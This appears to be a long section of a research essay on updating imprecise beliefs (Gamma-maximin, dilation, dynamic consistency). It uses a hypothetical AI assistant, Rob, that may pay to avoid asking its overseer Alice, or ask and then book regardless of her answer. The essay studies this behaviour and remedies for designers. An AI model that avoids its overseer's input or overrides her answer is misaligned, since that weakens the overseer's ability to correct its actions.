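The same answer can narrow a belief under Dempster's rule and widen it under the geometric rule, or the reverse. Gong and Meng illustrate this with made-up figures for a poll before the 2016 American election. Some respondents gave both their party and their voting intention, while others gave only one or neither, so Clinton's share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Once we learn which party a voter identifies with, whichever it is, the range for that voter's chance of supporting Clinton becomes 17% to 83% under full Bayesian updating, 29% to 71% under Dempster's rule, and 33% to 67% under the geometric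 rule. Gong and Meng prove that, for Choquet capacities of order 2, a yes-or-no finding that dilates a belief under either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule narrows it under the other.

These differences between the rules don't always affect what the agent does. Suppose the guard names B and prisoner A may then swap fates with C. All three rules favour the swap, because even under full Bayesian updating A's best chance of living is no higher than C's worst. If Alice's reliability ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, every rule has Rob book if she says yes and do nothing if she says no. The other rules give ranges inside the full Bayesian one, so if all the members agree on what to do after hearing Alice, the choice of rule makes no difference.

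### Learning how reliable the overseer is

Full Bayesian updating can keep Rob from learning how reliable Alice is, which is a better argument for dropping members than any in the hotel example so far. Suppose a designer has Rob ask Alice ten questions with known answers, and she gets nine right. If each member of Rob's committee is certain of its own value of q, full Bayesian updating changes none of those values. The results are very improbable for the member at 0.1, but its value stays at 0.1, so the range is still 0.1 to 0.9. Gong and Meng prove a related general result. If a probability could initially be anything from 0 to 1, neither full Bayesian updating nor the geometric rule can narrow the range, however strong the evidence.

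Augustin and Schollmeyer describe full Bayesian updating as *focusing*, which means applying existing knowledge to the case at hand without changing it. They contrast it with *revision*, which changes the knowledge itself, and suspect that the stricter revision rules are prone to overfitting. They discuss a compromise in which the agent keeps only the members that gave the finding at least α times the highest probability any member gave it. This is equivalent to full Bayesian updating at α = 0 and maximum-likelihood updating at α = 1.

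No value of α solves Rob's problem when Alice gives only a single reply. Rob ignores what she says, booking if α is above about 0.83 and doing nothing if it is lower. In the latter case, Rob would pay to avoid asking. But after the ten test questions, a rule with α = 0.2 keeps only reliabilities from about 0.66 to 0.9. These are all above 0.6, so Rob now wants to ask about the hotel and does what Alice says.

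Heyen objects to this family of rules. In his main example, an urn contains a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that could be either colour. A Bayesian gives the third ball an even chance of being black, while a Gamma-maximin agent allows any probability from 0 to 1. Both then see one black ball drawn and put back. The Bayesian's probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3. With α = 0.8, the Gamma-maximin agent's range becomes 3/4 to 1, so the agent that began with less confidence is now more willing to bet on black. Heyen proves that, for every α above 0, some similar case produces this reversal.

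Strict maximum-likelihood updating also makes Rob surer after hearing from Alice when it knows less about her reliability. If its range for her reliability is 0.3 to 0.7, either answer raises its probability that she likes the hotel from 0.6 to 0.78. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, either answer raises it to 0.99.

Full Bayesian updating doesn't have this defect, and Rob can use it to learn about Alice if no committee member is certain of her reliability. Heyen recommends this remedy, and Augustin and Schollmeyer mention the imprecise Dirichlet model, a well-known model that implements it. In one version, each member starts as if it had already seen two answers from Alice, and the members disagree only about what share of those were right. Before the test, their estimates of her reliability cover everything between 0 and 1. After she gets nine of ten right, they run from 9/12 to 11/12, or 0.75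 to about 0.92. Rob then wants to ask her about the hotel, and it books if she says yes and does nothing if she says no.

This seems a better approach for a designer than maximum-likelihood updating. It still depends on Alice being as reliable about hotels as she was in the test, but Rob doesn't have to infer her reliability from the same answer it is trying to interpret.

The two main rules, maximum-likelihood updating and full Bayesian updating, both have a formal justification, so that alone doesn't settle which to use. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the first from axioms about preferences, and Pires (2002) did the same for the second in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) treats both as special cases of a rule on which an agent that learns something new keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up only those it is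 less confident in. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* describes another variant, which revises a single benchmark probability function within a set of plausible ones, and reports that it accommodates most of the commonly observed biases in human probabilistic reasoning. That is an advantage in a model of people, but an overseer would probably prefer an assistant without those biases.

### An agent that is unsure how it will update

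So far, Rob has known exactly how it will revise its beliefs. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that an agent without this certainty can have good reason to reject free information, even if it has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility.

In the earlier case, Rob is 90% sure that Alice likes the hotel and knows that her answers are right 80% of the time. Rob should book even after a no, so if it is certain to update correctly, booking at once and asking are both worth 8. If Rob instead thinks it will overreact to a no and cancel with probability d, asking is worth less. The probability that Alice likes the hotel but says no is 0.18, and the probability that she dislikes it and says no is 0.08. Always cancelling after a no would therefore give up 1.8 in expected gains and avoid 0.8 in expected losses, a net loss of 1. Asking is then worth 8 − d, so Rob would rather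 not ask if d is above zero.

The preference is weak when d is small. If d is 0.01, any bonus for asking above 0.01 reverses it. The size of d also matters much less when the answer could change a correct decision. Suppose Rob is 60% sure that Alice likes the hotel and knows that she is right 90% of the time. Asking is then worth 5 if Rob updates correctly, compared with 2 for booking at once. If Rob takes her answer backwards with probability d, asking is worth

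5(1 − d) − 3d = 5 − 8d

Rob still prefers to ask as long as d is below 0.375, so it could misread more than a third of her answers and still benefit from hearing them.

Neth shows that if an agent has *any* chance of failing to conditionalise, there is *some* situation in which it should refuse information. These examples suggest that such situations are likely to be found where a correct update would rarely or never change the decision. An overseer may still care about these situations. In the first example, Rob avoids Alice's answer because it might obey her. Rob counts obeying her as a mistake because it is 90% confident in the hotel, but that confidence may itself be mistaken. The bonus needed to offset this preference also grows with the stakes, so a designer can't rely on one small bonus, fixed in advance, for every situation.

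Neth gives two reasons to expect d to be above zero in real systems. The first is that exact conditioning is hard to compute. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent many related probabilities. It is therefore at least as hard as a large class of problems, including the travelling salesperson problem, for which no fast general method is known. Later work showed that even approximating the result is NP-hard, and that with continuous quantities no algorithm can do exact conditioning in every case. The second reason is that an agent is a physical system whose updating mechanism can break down, and a sufficiently advanced agent will presumably realise this.

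The computational results concern the hardest cases of a general problem. They count against a guarantee that covers every question an agent might ask, which is what the off-switch theorem was supposed to provide. They don't show that d is large whenever an agent asks a simple question, since working out what a yes from Alice means takes one line of arithmetic.

Some departures from textbook conditioning preserve the value of asking. Alice's message might arrive over a bad line, leaving Rob unsure whether she said yes. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to a method that handles such evidence through likelihood ratios. For example, if what Rob heard is four times as likely when Alice likes the hotel as when she doesn't, Rob's probability that she likes it rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. An agent that uses this method never expects to lose by waiting for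 free evidence. So Rob need not avoid the question because it might be unsure what Alice said, though doubt about its own response can make it do so.

### Reflection and what it would cost

With imprecise beliefs, Rob can be certain of its updating rule and still not want to ask. To explain why, the philosopher Das argued in 2023 that imprecise beliefs conflict with the value of free evidence when the agent's updating rule violates a weak reflection principle. He calls an inquiry with such a rule "unreflective".

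Reflection principles require an agent's present opinions to fit the opinions it expects to have later. For exact probabilities, the usual version requires the present probability to equal the weighted average of the probabilities the agent foresees. If Rob knows that Alice is 90% reliable, it expects to reach 0.93 with probability 0.58 and 0.14 with probability 0.42. The weighted average is 0.6, Rob's starting probability. Conditioning guarantees this match for any single probability function.

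A credal set has no single average to compare, so a reflection principle for imprecise beliefs has to be looser. One modest version, which White used to argue against imprecise beliefs, requires an agent to adopt now any range that it knows it will hold whatever it learns. Full Bayesian updating violates even this version, because either answer from Alice widens Rob's exact 0.6 into a range. Maximum-likelihood updating also violates it, because Rob goes from 0.6 to 0.93.

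Rob could satisfy the requirement by adopting the wider range now. It would then refuse to book even without asking, so asking would leave it no worse off. But its 0.6 might rest on a long record of Alice's past trips, and Rob would have to disregard that record just because it planned to ask her a question. The range Rob had to adopt would also depend on whom it planned to ask. Suppose Rob could ask a friend of Alice's whose reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Either answer from the friend would lead to a range of 0.39 to 0.78, so Rob would have to hold that range now if it planned to ask the friend, and 0.14 to 0.93 if it planned to ask Alice.

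Rob could also keep its 0.6 whatever the answer, but then asking would be pointless. Or its designer could allow only credal sets that never cause the problem. That would rule out some states of ignorance about an overseer that the evidence may well justify, and representing such ignorance was the reason for using a credal set.

The modest requirement would not even prevent every refusal to ask. If Alice's reliability ranges from 0.55 to 0.9, Rob expects different ranges after a yes and after a no, so there is no single range for it to adopt now. It would still give up 0.5 to avoid asking. Preventing this would require a stronger principle about how the ranges after different answers are related, like the one some economists impose when they restrict agents to "rectangular" sets of beliefs.

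Das traces the refusal of free evidence to norms that assess an agent's choices one moment at a time, rather than concluding that agents must always satisfy reflection. He proposes a norm for choices made over time, under which gathering and using free evidence remains rational even in unreflective inquiries. Rob could then keep both its precise opinion of the hotel and its vague opinion of Alice, as long as it coordinates what it does now with what it will do after she replies.

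## Whether the agent keeps to its plan after hearing the answer

Under Das's proposal, Rob should coordinate what it does before and after Alice replies. The simplest way is to make a plan and keep to it. If Rob could rely on itself to book the hotel whatever Alice said, asking her first would be worth 2, the same as booking at once. Rob avoids her answer only because it knows it would abandon this plan whether she said yes or no.

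### Why an ambiguity-averse agent has to give something up

In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond argued that agents who choose sensibly over time must obey the principles of expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson set out a simple version of the argument in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. It uses dynamic consistency, consequentialism and a third requirement, reduction, which is that an agent should value a plan exactly as it values a single choice with the same result in every case.

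Suppose an agent prefers g to f now, but would prefer f to g after learning whether E is true, whatever the answer. It will soon learn the answer and can then choose f or g. By reduction, the best plan is to choose g either way, because this plan has the same results as choosing g now. By consequentialism, the agent will choose f either way, because it will then consider only what can still happen. The agent therefore abandons its plan whatever it learns, which violates dynamic consistency. An agent that meets all three requirements can't have these preferences, so it must obey the sure-thing principle.

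Rob's preferences fit this pattern, with "Alice says yes" as E, doing nothing as f and booking as g. Rob therefore has to give up one of the three requirements or stop being averse to ambiguity.

If Rob gives up dynamic consistency and is *myopic*, meaning that it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it asks Alice, intending to book, but then does nothing. A sophisticated Rob foresees the change of mind and books without asking. Alice might well prefer the myopic version because it at least asks, although her answer doesn't affect what it does.

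### Keeping to the plan

A resolute Rob adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, so it gives up consequentialism. Asking then cannot do harm, because every option Rob has without asking is still available as a plan that ignores the answer. This holds for any credal set and any rule that ranks plans, including Gamma-maximin.

Bradley and Stefánsson think resoluteness is reasonable in some cases but not in this one. They contrast this case with one about fairness, in which someone has one item to give away and tosses a coin to decide between two people. A third person would get slightly more out of the item, so giving it to them after the toss would be more efficient. But overriding the result would take away the fair chance the toss gave the two people, so there is still a reason to keep to the plan.

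They find no such lasting benefit in Ellsberg's urn. Once the chooser learns something about the ball, a bet with known chances becomes one with unknown chances. A chooser who cares about known chances could keep to the plan only by ignoring this change. They therefore give up reduction and allow the chooser to value a bet differently depending on whether more information will arrive before the final choice. This defends the sophisticated Rob against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make Rob more willing to ask.

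The case for resoluteness is stronger when the agent is a machine that makes many similar decisions for someone else. Every member of Rob's committee agrees that booking regardless of the answer is worth 2 and that never booking is worth 0. Across a hundred such hotels, Rob would gain about 200 for Alice by keeping to its plan, however reliable she was, and nothing by reconsidering after each answer.

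The drawback for an overseer is that keeping to this plan means ignoring her. As before, following Alice's answer has a better worst case than booking regardless only if her lowest reliability is above 0.6. Below that, the resolute Rob is willing to ask, but it books the hotel even if she says no. The sophisticated Rob would book it without asking. Alice at least hears about the booking in advance from the resolute Rob, so she might stop it another way. But Rob gains nothing by asking her, so even a slight disadvantage to sending a message would be enough to keep it from asking.

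### Updating to protect the plan

Rob could also keep to its plan without ignoring its current beliefs, if it revised those beliefs so that the plan still looked best. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) proposes rules of this kind for Gamma-maximin agents. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some members of its credal set. Which members it uses depends on its preferences and the options it had, as well as on what it has learned.

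After a yes, Rob is still willing to book if it keeps only the members that put Alice's reliability at 0.4 or more. After a no, it is still willing to book if it keeps only those that put it at 0.6 or less. In both cases, Rob's probability that she likes the hotel then runs from 0.5 to 0.93. Booking is exactly as good as doing nothing in the worst case, so Rob has no reason to change its plan. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for updates of this kind and describes them as easy to implement.

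Maximum-likelihood updating also drops members of the committee, but it drops those that predicted the answer badly. Here, Rob drops the members that would make it change its plan, so its beliefs about Alice after she answers depend on what it was planning to do. Suppose she would lose 20 instead of 10 from a mistaken booking. Rob's best plan would then be not to book, and it could keep every member and still follow that plan. After the same yes from Alice, its probability that she likes the hotel would range from 0.14 to 0.93. The size of a possible loss is no evidence about her taste, so it is hard to accept the narrower range Rob reaches when the loss is 10 as a description of what it has learned, even if that range leads to the right action.

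Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, avoids this problem. It describes agents that judge plans by the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Such an agent can keep to its plan without dropping any distributions when it updates. For each distribution, the update keeps the probability of what happened and the plan's expected value in the cases that did not happen.

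Suppose Rob plans to book either way and Alice says yes. Under the member at 0.9, this answer had a probability of 0.58 and booking is now worth 8.6, so booking after a yes contributes 5. Booking after a no contributes −3, for a total of 2. Under the member at 0.1, booking contributes −3 after a yes and 5 after a no, so the total is again 2. If Rob does nothing after the yes, only the contribution from the no remains, which is −3 in the worst case. Booking has a worst-case total of 2, so Rob books as planned.

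Rob departs from consequentialism by counting what it would have gained or lost if Alice had said no, even though it knows that she said yes. This reproduces the ranking of plans that Rob had at the start, so Rob still follows her answer only if her lowest reliability is above 0.6.

Testing Alice beforehand may not help either. Suppose Rob's plan can include the ten questions with known answers, and each member of its committee is certain of its own value of q. For the member at 0.5, Alice's answer about the hotel is no better than a coin toss, however well she did in the test, so any plan that might cancel the booking after a good test score is worth slightly less than 2. Booking regardless is worth 2 to every member, so it still has the best worst case, and Rob would ignore Alice even if she got all ten questions right.

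The remedy, as for full Bayesian updating, is to use members that are unsure how reliable Alice is. Suppose each member starts with an estimate of her reliability between 10% and 90%, and gives that estimate as much weight as two observed answers. Then every member thinks it worthwhile to follow her after she gets at least nine of the ten right, so a resolute Rob would adopt a plan that lets Alice earn its trust. A designer who wants an agent to keep to its plans therefore has to give it original beliefs that allow it to learn, because the agent won't reconsider the plan later.

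### Widening the belief beforehand

Epstein and Schneider (2003) found a way for a Gamma-maximin agent to satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. The agent conditions every member of its credal set on what it learns, as usual, but the set must be *rectangular*. This means that any member's probabilities for the possible findings can go together with any members' conditional probabilities after each finding. In symbols, the set must have the form

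C = { Σ p(E) × p_E : p in C₀, and p_E in C_E for each finding E }

where C₀ is a set of probability functions over the findings, and C_E is the set of beliefs that the agent might hold after finding E. The agent can choose an element from each of these sets independently, and the combination must belong to C.

Most credal sets are not rectangular, but adding the missing combinations makes them so. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, call the result the rectangular hull. They illustrate it with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the chooser will learn whether the ball is a particular one of the two doubtful colours (yellow, in the colours used earlier). One member of the credal set gives yellow a probability of 0, so "not yellow" is certain. Another gives black a probability of 0, so a ball that is not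 yellow must be red. Combining these two certainties gives red a probability of 1. Combining the second member's probability of 1/3 for "not yellow" with the first member's probability of 1/3 for red given "not yellow" gives red a probability of 1/9. The hull contains every probability for red from 1/9 to 1, even though a third of the balls are known to be red.

With this wider set, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for bet III (red or yellow) and 0 for bet IV (black or yellow). The chooser now prefers III and would still prefer it after hearing that the ball is not yellow, so there is no change of mind. But the wider set no longer produces the preference for IV over III, which is half of the pattern that imprecise beliefs were supposed to explain.

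Riedel and colleagues show that in this example the agent can't avoid the problem by selecting a smaller rectangular set from the probabilities that fit the known facts, because every such set contains only one probability function, which would remove the ambiguity. They therefore allow the agent to use probabilities within the hull that contradict what it knows. They regard this as a sophisticated response to a conflict between the agent's information and the order in which it will learn things. The hull adds nothing to the beliefs the agent might hold after a finding. Information never has negative value for an agent whose set is rectangular.

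For Rob, the missing combinations treat Alice as unreliable if she says yes and reliable if she says no, or the reverse. Under the first combination, she probably dislikes the hotel whichever answer she gives. Adding all the missing combinations widens Rob's original belief from 0.6 to a range of 0.14 to 0.93, the same range it would have after either answer. Rob no longer wants to book, so it does nothing whether or not it asks. It has no motive to avoid Alice, but only because it now ignores its own good evidence about her taste.

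The results are more encouraging when Rob knows more about Alice. The table compares the two earlier versions of Rob with one that uses the rectangular hull.

| Range for q | Sophisticated, original belief | Resolute, original belief | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | pays 2 to avoid asking, books | willing to ask, books anyway | willing to ask, never books |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | pays 1.5 to avoid asking, books | willing to ask, books anyway | pays 0.5 to ask, obeys |
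| 0.55 to 0.9 | pays 0.5 to avoid asking, books | willing to ask, books anyway | pays 1.5 to ask, obeys |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | pays 1 to ask, obeys | pays 1 to ask, obeys | pays 3 to ask, obeys |

With the hull, Rob asks Alice and does what she says as long as her lowest reliability is above 0.4, rather than above 0.6. For example, if her reliability ranges from 0.55 to 0.9, Rob's belief before asking widens to between 0.40 and 0.77. Rob is no longer confident enough to book on its own, but a yes from Alice still raises its probability to at least 0.65, which is enough to book. An overseer might well accept this loss of confidence, at least where doing nothing is safe.

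But the hull depends on what the agent is about to learn. Hanany and Klibanoff note in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events on which their agent updates, because otherwise the agent would become an expected-utility maximiser. A designer would have to specify in advance which questions the agent will ask and in what order. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a similar condition for another leading theory of ambiguity aversion, so the restriction isn't unique to Gamma-maximin. Economists have also proposed weaker forms of dynamic consistency that restrict the agent's beliefs less.

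Another problem arises if asking is optional. The figures in the last column depend on Rob already holding the wider belief when it decides whether to ask. If Rob would go back to 0.6 after deciding not to ask, booking would again be worth 2, and with a range of 0.55 to 0.9 Rob would again prefer not to hear from Alice.

### Consistency with what the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, builds his account on this dependence of belief on expected information. He argues that economists have misunderstood what dynamic consistency requires. On his view, an agent plans for the situations it thinks might arise, so its present preferences should agree with those it expects to have in these situations. They needn't agree with its preferences in situations that a theorist has chosen.

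In his example, an investor is considering a company that is testing its only drug. She has solid evidence that the chance of a regular result is 1/3, but she doesn't know how the remaining probability divides between a good result and a bad one. The probabilities have the same structure as in Ellsberg's urn. She prefers a bet that pays on "good or bad" to one that pays on "regular or bad", but if she learned that the result was not bad, she would prefer the second bet.

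According to the usual argument, this is inconsistent, but that argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the result is bad. If she thinks that the company might also say nothing, she expects to compare the bets in one of two situations. She would prefer the second bet if she heard "not bad", but would still prefer the first if she heard nothing. Hill's version of dynamic consistency restricts her preference now only if she expects to find one bet at least as good as the other in every situation and better in at least one, in which case she must prefer that bet. Neither bet meets this condition, so she may prefer either one now.

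Hill proves that if she knows she will learn only whether the result is bad, consistency requires her beliefs to be rectangular. With rectangular beliefs she would not have the Ellsberg preferences, so if she has them and is consistent, she must expect to learn something else.

Hill uses the same idea to explain why people turn down free information. Deciding to get information changes what you expect to learn, which can affect your beliefs before the information arrives. He compares this to buying insurance, where the probability of damage may depend on which policy you buy. An agent should therefore judge each option by the beliefs that it would have after choosing it. Hill proves that, for a consistent Gamma-maximin agent, information never has negative value, whatever the later options, if and only if

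C(I) ⊆ C

where C(I) is the agent's credal set just after it decides to get the information, and C is its credal set just after it decides not to.

Suppose the investor expects to learn whether the result is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she would get both answers, her set of probabilities shrinks and she accepts the offer. If she would get the second answer instead of the first, her probability of a regular result can widen from exactly 1/3 to the whole range from 2/15 to 4/5, and for some bets she would rather decline the offer. Hill concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent turns down information only if it has an opportunity cost, because it displaces something the agent otherwise expected to learn. Declining would then be reasonable.

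This conclusion doesn't fit Rob. Either answer from Alice would leave Rob with a range of 0.14 to 0.93, so Hill's version of consistency requires Rob to hold that range as soon as it decides to ask. If it decides not to ask, it holds exactly 0.6. The range doesn't lie within the single value 0.6, so Hill's condition fails, and Rob turns down the answer by 2 to 0. But Alice's answer doesn't displace any other information, because Rob wasn't expecting any.

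Hill's formal results still hold in this case. He defines one source of information as at least as informative as another if every agent with these beliefs would value it at least as highly, whatever the agent's utilities and options. By this standard, asking Alice is not as informative as asking nobody. When Rob hears the answer, it loses the precision of its original 0.6, which is just dilation. Calling that loss an opportunity cost doesn't explain why an agent should accept it.

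Hill also points out that there is always some way to revise beliefs that makes the information welcome. Since Rob starts from the single number 0.6, it would have to hold exactly 0.6 again after deciding to ask. It could do this by settling on an exact figure for Alice's reliability, but then its beliefs about her would no longer be imprecise.

Hill's account is more useful when Alice's answer will arrive anyway. If Rob expects her to answer whatever Rob does, C and C(I) are the same, and Hill's result implies that Rob never prefers to act before her answer arrives. With a reliability range of 0.55 to 0.9, waiting is worth 1.5, while booking immediately has a worst case of −2. A designer could therefore have the overseer comment on every proposal, so that the agent never has to decide whether to ask. This works only if the agent's present beliefs take the coming answer into account. A sophisticated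 Rob that stayed at 0.6 would book before Alice could reply.

### Is it absurd to turn down information?

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein published a critical assessment of the literature on ambiguity aversion. One of their main complaints was that the literature has no convincing account of rational choice over time. Hill lists them among the critics who object that ambiguity-averse agents would sometimes turn down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that if a theory leads to such absurd behaviour, its users shouldn't present Ellsberg's pattern as a rational response to ambiguity, and that the pattern might just be a mistake people make in experiments.

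Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the behaviour is less strange than it sounds. Bradley and Stefánsson report that he considers "information aversion" a misleading name, because the agent avoids only information that would interfere with its goals. Suppose you can bet on drawing red or black from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two, and you flip a fair coin to choose the colour. Your chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the mixture. If you see how the coin landed before you place the bet, you face a bet on one colour with an unknown chance of winning.

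That is a good defence when the news is a coin toss, which isn't evidence about the urn. Rob's case is harder to defend, because nearly every member of its committee thinks Alice's answer is evidence about the hotel. By avoiding her answer, Rob protects its hedge but gives up evidence directly relevant to what it should do.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that the difficulties with choice over time are disconcerting, but doubts that they are fatal. He suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, these difficulties may be real and we may have to get used to them. Economists' ideas about updating come from theories with exact probabilities, and may not all hold without them.

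Nehring objects that the standard theories describe ambiguity-averse choices without explaining why those choices are a rational response to poor evidence. He prefers to start from a set of reasonable probabilities and accept that the agent can't always compare its options, as in maximality. The agent then conditions each probability separately, which Nehring says avoids the inconsistency that comes with ambiguity aversion. But the agent still has to choose between options it can't compare, and simply picking one seems arbitrary.

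Nehring illustrates his answer with a version of Pascal's wager in which there are more than twenty rival gods. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. A secular life is worth −10 if any of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Each faith beats a secular life if its god has a probability of at least 5%, which seems a modest hope. But the evidence for each god is the same, and more than twenty rival gods can't all have a probability of 5%. Choosing any one of them therefore relies on a hope that you couldn't consistently extend to the others, and Nehring's character ends up choosing the secular life.

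Similar reasoning counts against Rob doing nothing whichever answer Alice gives. Doing nothing after a yes makes sense only if Alice's reliability is below 0.4, and doing nothing after a no makes sense only if it is above 0.6. No committee member accepts both, so none would choose a policy of never booking. If Rob noticed this before asking, it would have a principled reason to reject that policy. But the argument counts only against never booking, and doesn't settle whether Rob should follow Alice's answer or ignore it.

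### Which principle people give up

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on what people do when they can't keep both principles. The 157 participants in Rotterdam could win €10 by betting on the colour of a card.

The first bag held 33 red cards and 67 blue and yellow cards in unknown proportions. Each participant bet on one colour and then on a pair of colours. Someone who chose red, and then the pair "blue and yellow", counted as ambiguity-averse. Red was slightly less likely to win than blue or yellow was on average, so choosing red in the first bet lowered expected winnings by about 5 cents. On this test, 51 participants were ambiguity-averse, 66 were neutral, 12 were ambiguity-seeking, and the other 28 gave mixed answers.

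The second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same mixture of colours among the odd numbers as among the even ones. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even is a hedge that wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many are blue, whereas betting on red both times wins on 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let everyone choose again. The announcement left those who had hedged with a bet on a single colour at unknown chances, and Rob is in the same position once Alice has answered.

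Among the ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency by changing their choice, while 26% violated consequentialism by choosing differently than they had from the first bag, where they had no earlier plan. Among the neutral participants, 21% violated each principle. The contrast was sharper among the 22 ambiguity-averse participants who had chosen a hedge, of whom 17 switched to red after the announcement and only 4 kept to their plan.

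Many of the others looked consistent only because they had first made a poor choice. Nineteen ambiguity-averse participants satisfied both principles, but 18 of them had bet on red for both odd and even, although the hedge gave a higher known chance of winning. If we don't count such choices as consistent, only about 18% of the ambiguity-averse participants kept to their plans. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues found 14.5%, although its participants only imagined receiving the information.

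The test of consequentialism relies on people having seen the two bags as equivalent, even though different people had filled them. Mistakes also cost only a few cents. But in both experiments, ambiguity-averse people mostly abandoned a hedge once part of the uncertainty was gone, as the sophisticated Rob expects to do. The participants in Rotterdam did not know that they would hear about the number and choose again, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid to avoid the announcement.

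## Which questions an ambiguity-averse agent will accept answers to

Every remedy so far changes the agent's decision rule, its updating or the way it treats its plans. A designer can instead leave the agent alone and change the question. An agent that combines Gamma-maximin, full Bayesian updating and sophisticated choice refuses some free answers, but there is a large class of answers it never has a reason to refuse.

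### News about the urn and news about the ball

In Ellsberg's urn, a chooser who prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow) switches to III on hearing that the drawn ball is not yellow. Suppose someone instead tells the chooser how many of the 60 black and yellow balls are black. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3 whatever the number is. If 10 are black, III wins on 80 of the 90 balls, so the chooser switches to it. If 50 are black, III wins on only 40, so the chooser stays with IV. The chance of winning is therefore always at least 2/3, which IV guaranteed even without the count. So this chooser might pay to avoid news about the drawn ball, but has no reason to avoid a count of the balls in the urn.

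Tallon and Vergnaud (2006), in *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency*, use this difference to answer Hammond's argument that agents who choose sensibly over time must maximise expected utility. They replace full dynamic consistency with a weaker requirement that does not imply the whole sure-thing principle. They show that models with multiple priors, such as Gamma-maximin, meet this requirement when the information reduces imprecision, as in their example of news about the proportion of black and yellow balls.

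A short calculation shows why such news can't hurt a Gamma-maximin agent. Suppose the news will reveal which probability function p in the credal set is correct. The agent will then choose the best option according to p, so the worst case of learning is on the left below, and the worst case of choosing now is on the right:

min_p max_f E_p[f] ≥ max_f min_p E_p[f]

To prove this, let f* be the option with the best worst case now. Whichever p turns out to be correct, the best option under p is at least as good under p as f* is, and f* is at least as good under p as it is in its own worst case. This holds for every p, including the least favourable one.

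The argument also works if the news only narrows down the committee. Whichever members remain, f* is still available, and its worst case over them can't be lower than its worst case over the whole committee. This holds because the news rules out some members without changing the opinions of the rest. Alice's reply about the hotel instead rules out nobody and moves the members' opinions of the hotel in different directions.

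News that picks out a single probability function also passes Hill's test, which requires that deciding to get the information not widen the agent's beliefs. With only one probability function left, a convex credal set has no missing combinations to add.

### Asking how to read an answer before asking for it

In Rob's case, Alice's reliability q corresponds to the urn. Rob still puts the probability that she likes the hotel at 0.6 and assumes only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose Rob can first learn q exactly from a record that compares her past replies with what she turned out to want. Learning q tells Rob nothing about the hotel, so booking is still worth 2. But Rob now has exact probabilities, so Good's theorem applies and Rob has no objection to hearing her reply. It can follow her answer, do the opposite or book regardless, whichever is best for that q, so the result is worth at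 least 2 for every value of q.

The next table gives worst-case values for the ranges of q used earlier, and for a case in which q can only be 0.1 or 0.9.

| Range for q | Book without asking | Hear the reply only | Learn q, then hear the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

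In every row, learning q first leaves Rob at least as well off as booking without asking. It also keeps him from avoiding Alice because his vague opinion of her reliability falls below the 0.6 threshold. If he learns from the record that she is right 90% of the time, he asks her about the hotel and does what she says.

It matters whether Rob can learn q before or only after hearing Alice's reply. Suppose Rob hears the reply first and can then look up q for a fee of 0.01. If she says yes, the worst case from looking up q is that q turns out to be low and Rob does nothing, which it could have done without paying. So Rob neither looks up q nor books. If Rob foresees this, it will again want to avoid her reply. A designer should therefore supply the evidence about reliability before the reply or together with it.

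*When Ignorance is Bliss* explains why an agent must learn how an answer relates to the truth before it will use the answer. Suppose an agent knows the probability of an outcome but not how the outcome relates to what it observes. The action that is best without the observation has the same expected payoff whatever that relation is, while any other action does worse under some possible relation. Ignoring the observation therefore gives the best worst-case expected payoff. A resolute Rob books regardless of what Alice says for the same reason. With evidence about q, Rob can learn how Alice's answers relate to the truth, and so has a reason to use them.

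### Safe questions that are not worth a cent

In the first three rows of the table, learning q and hearing the reply is worth 2, the same as not asking. Rob will accept these answers if they are free, but will decline them if there is any charge for the record.

This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The two sides of the inequality above are equal if the agent can randomise among finitely many options and the credal set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every average of its members. Then, for some member of the committee, no option does better than the agent's best hedge. If the news might be that this member is right, asking has the same worst case as not asking. In Rob's case, this happens for any q from 0.4 to 0.6, because a reply from someone that unreliable can't improve on booking.

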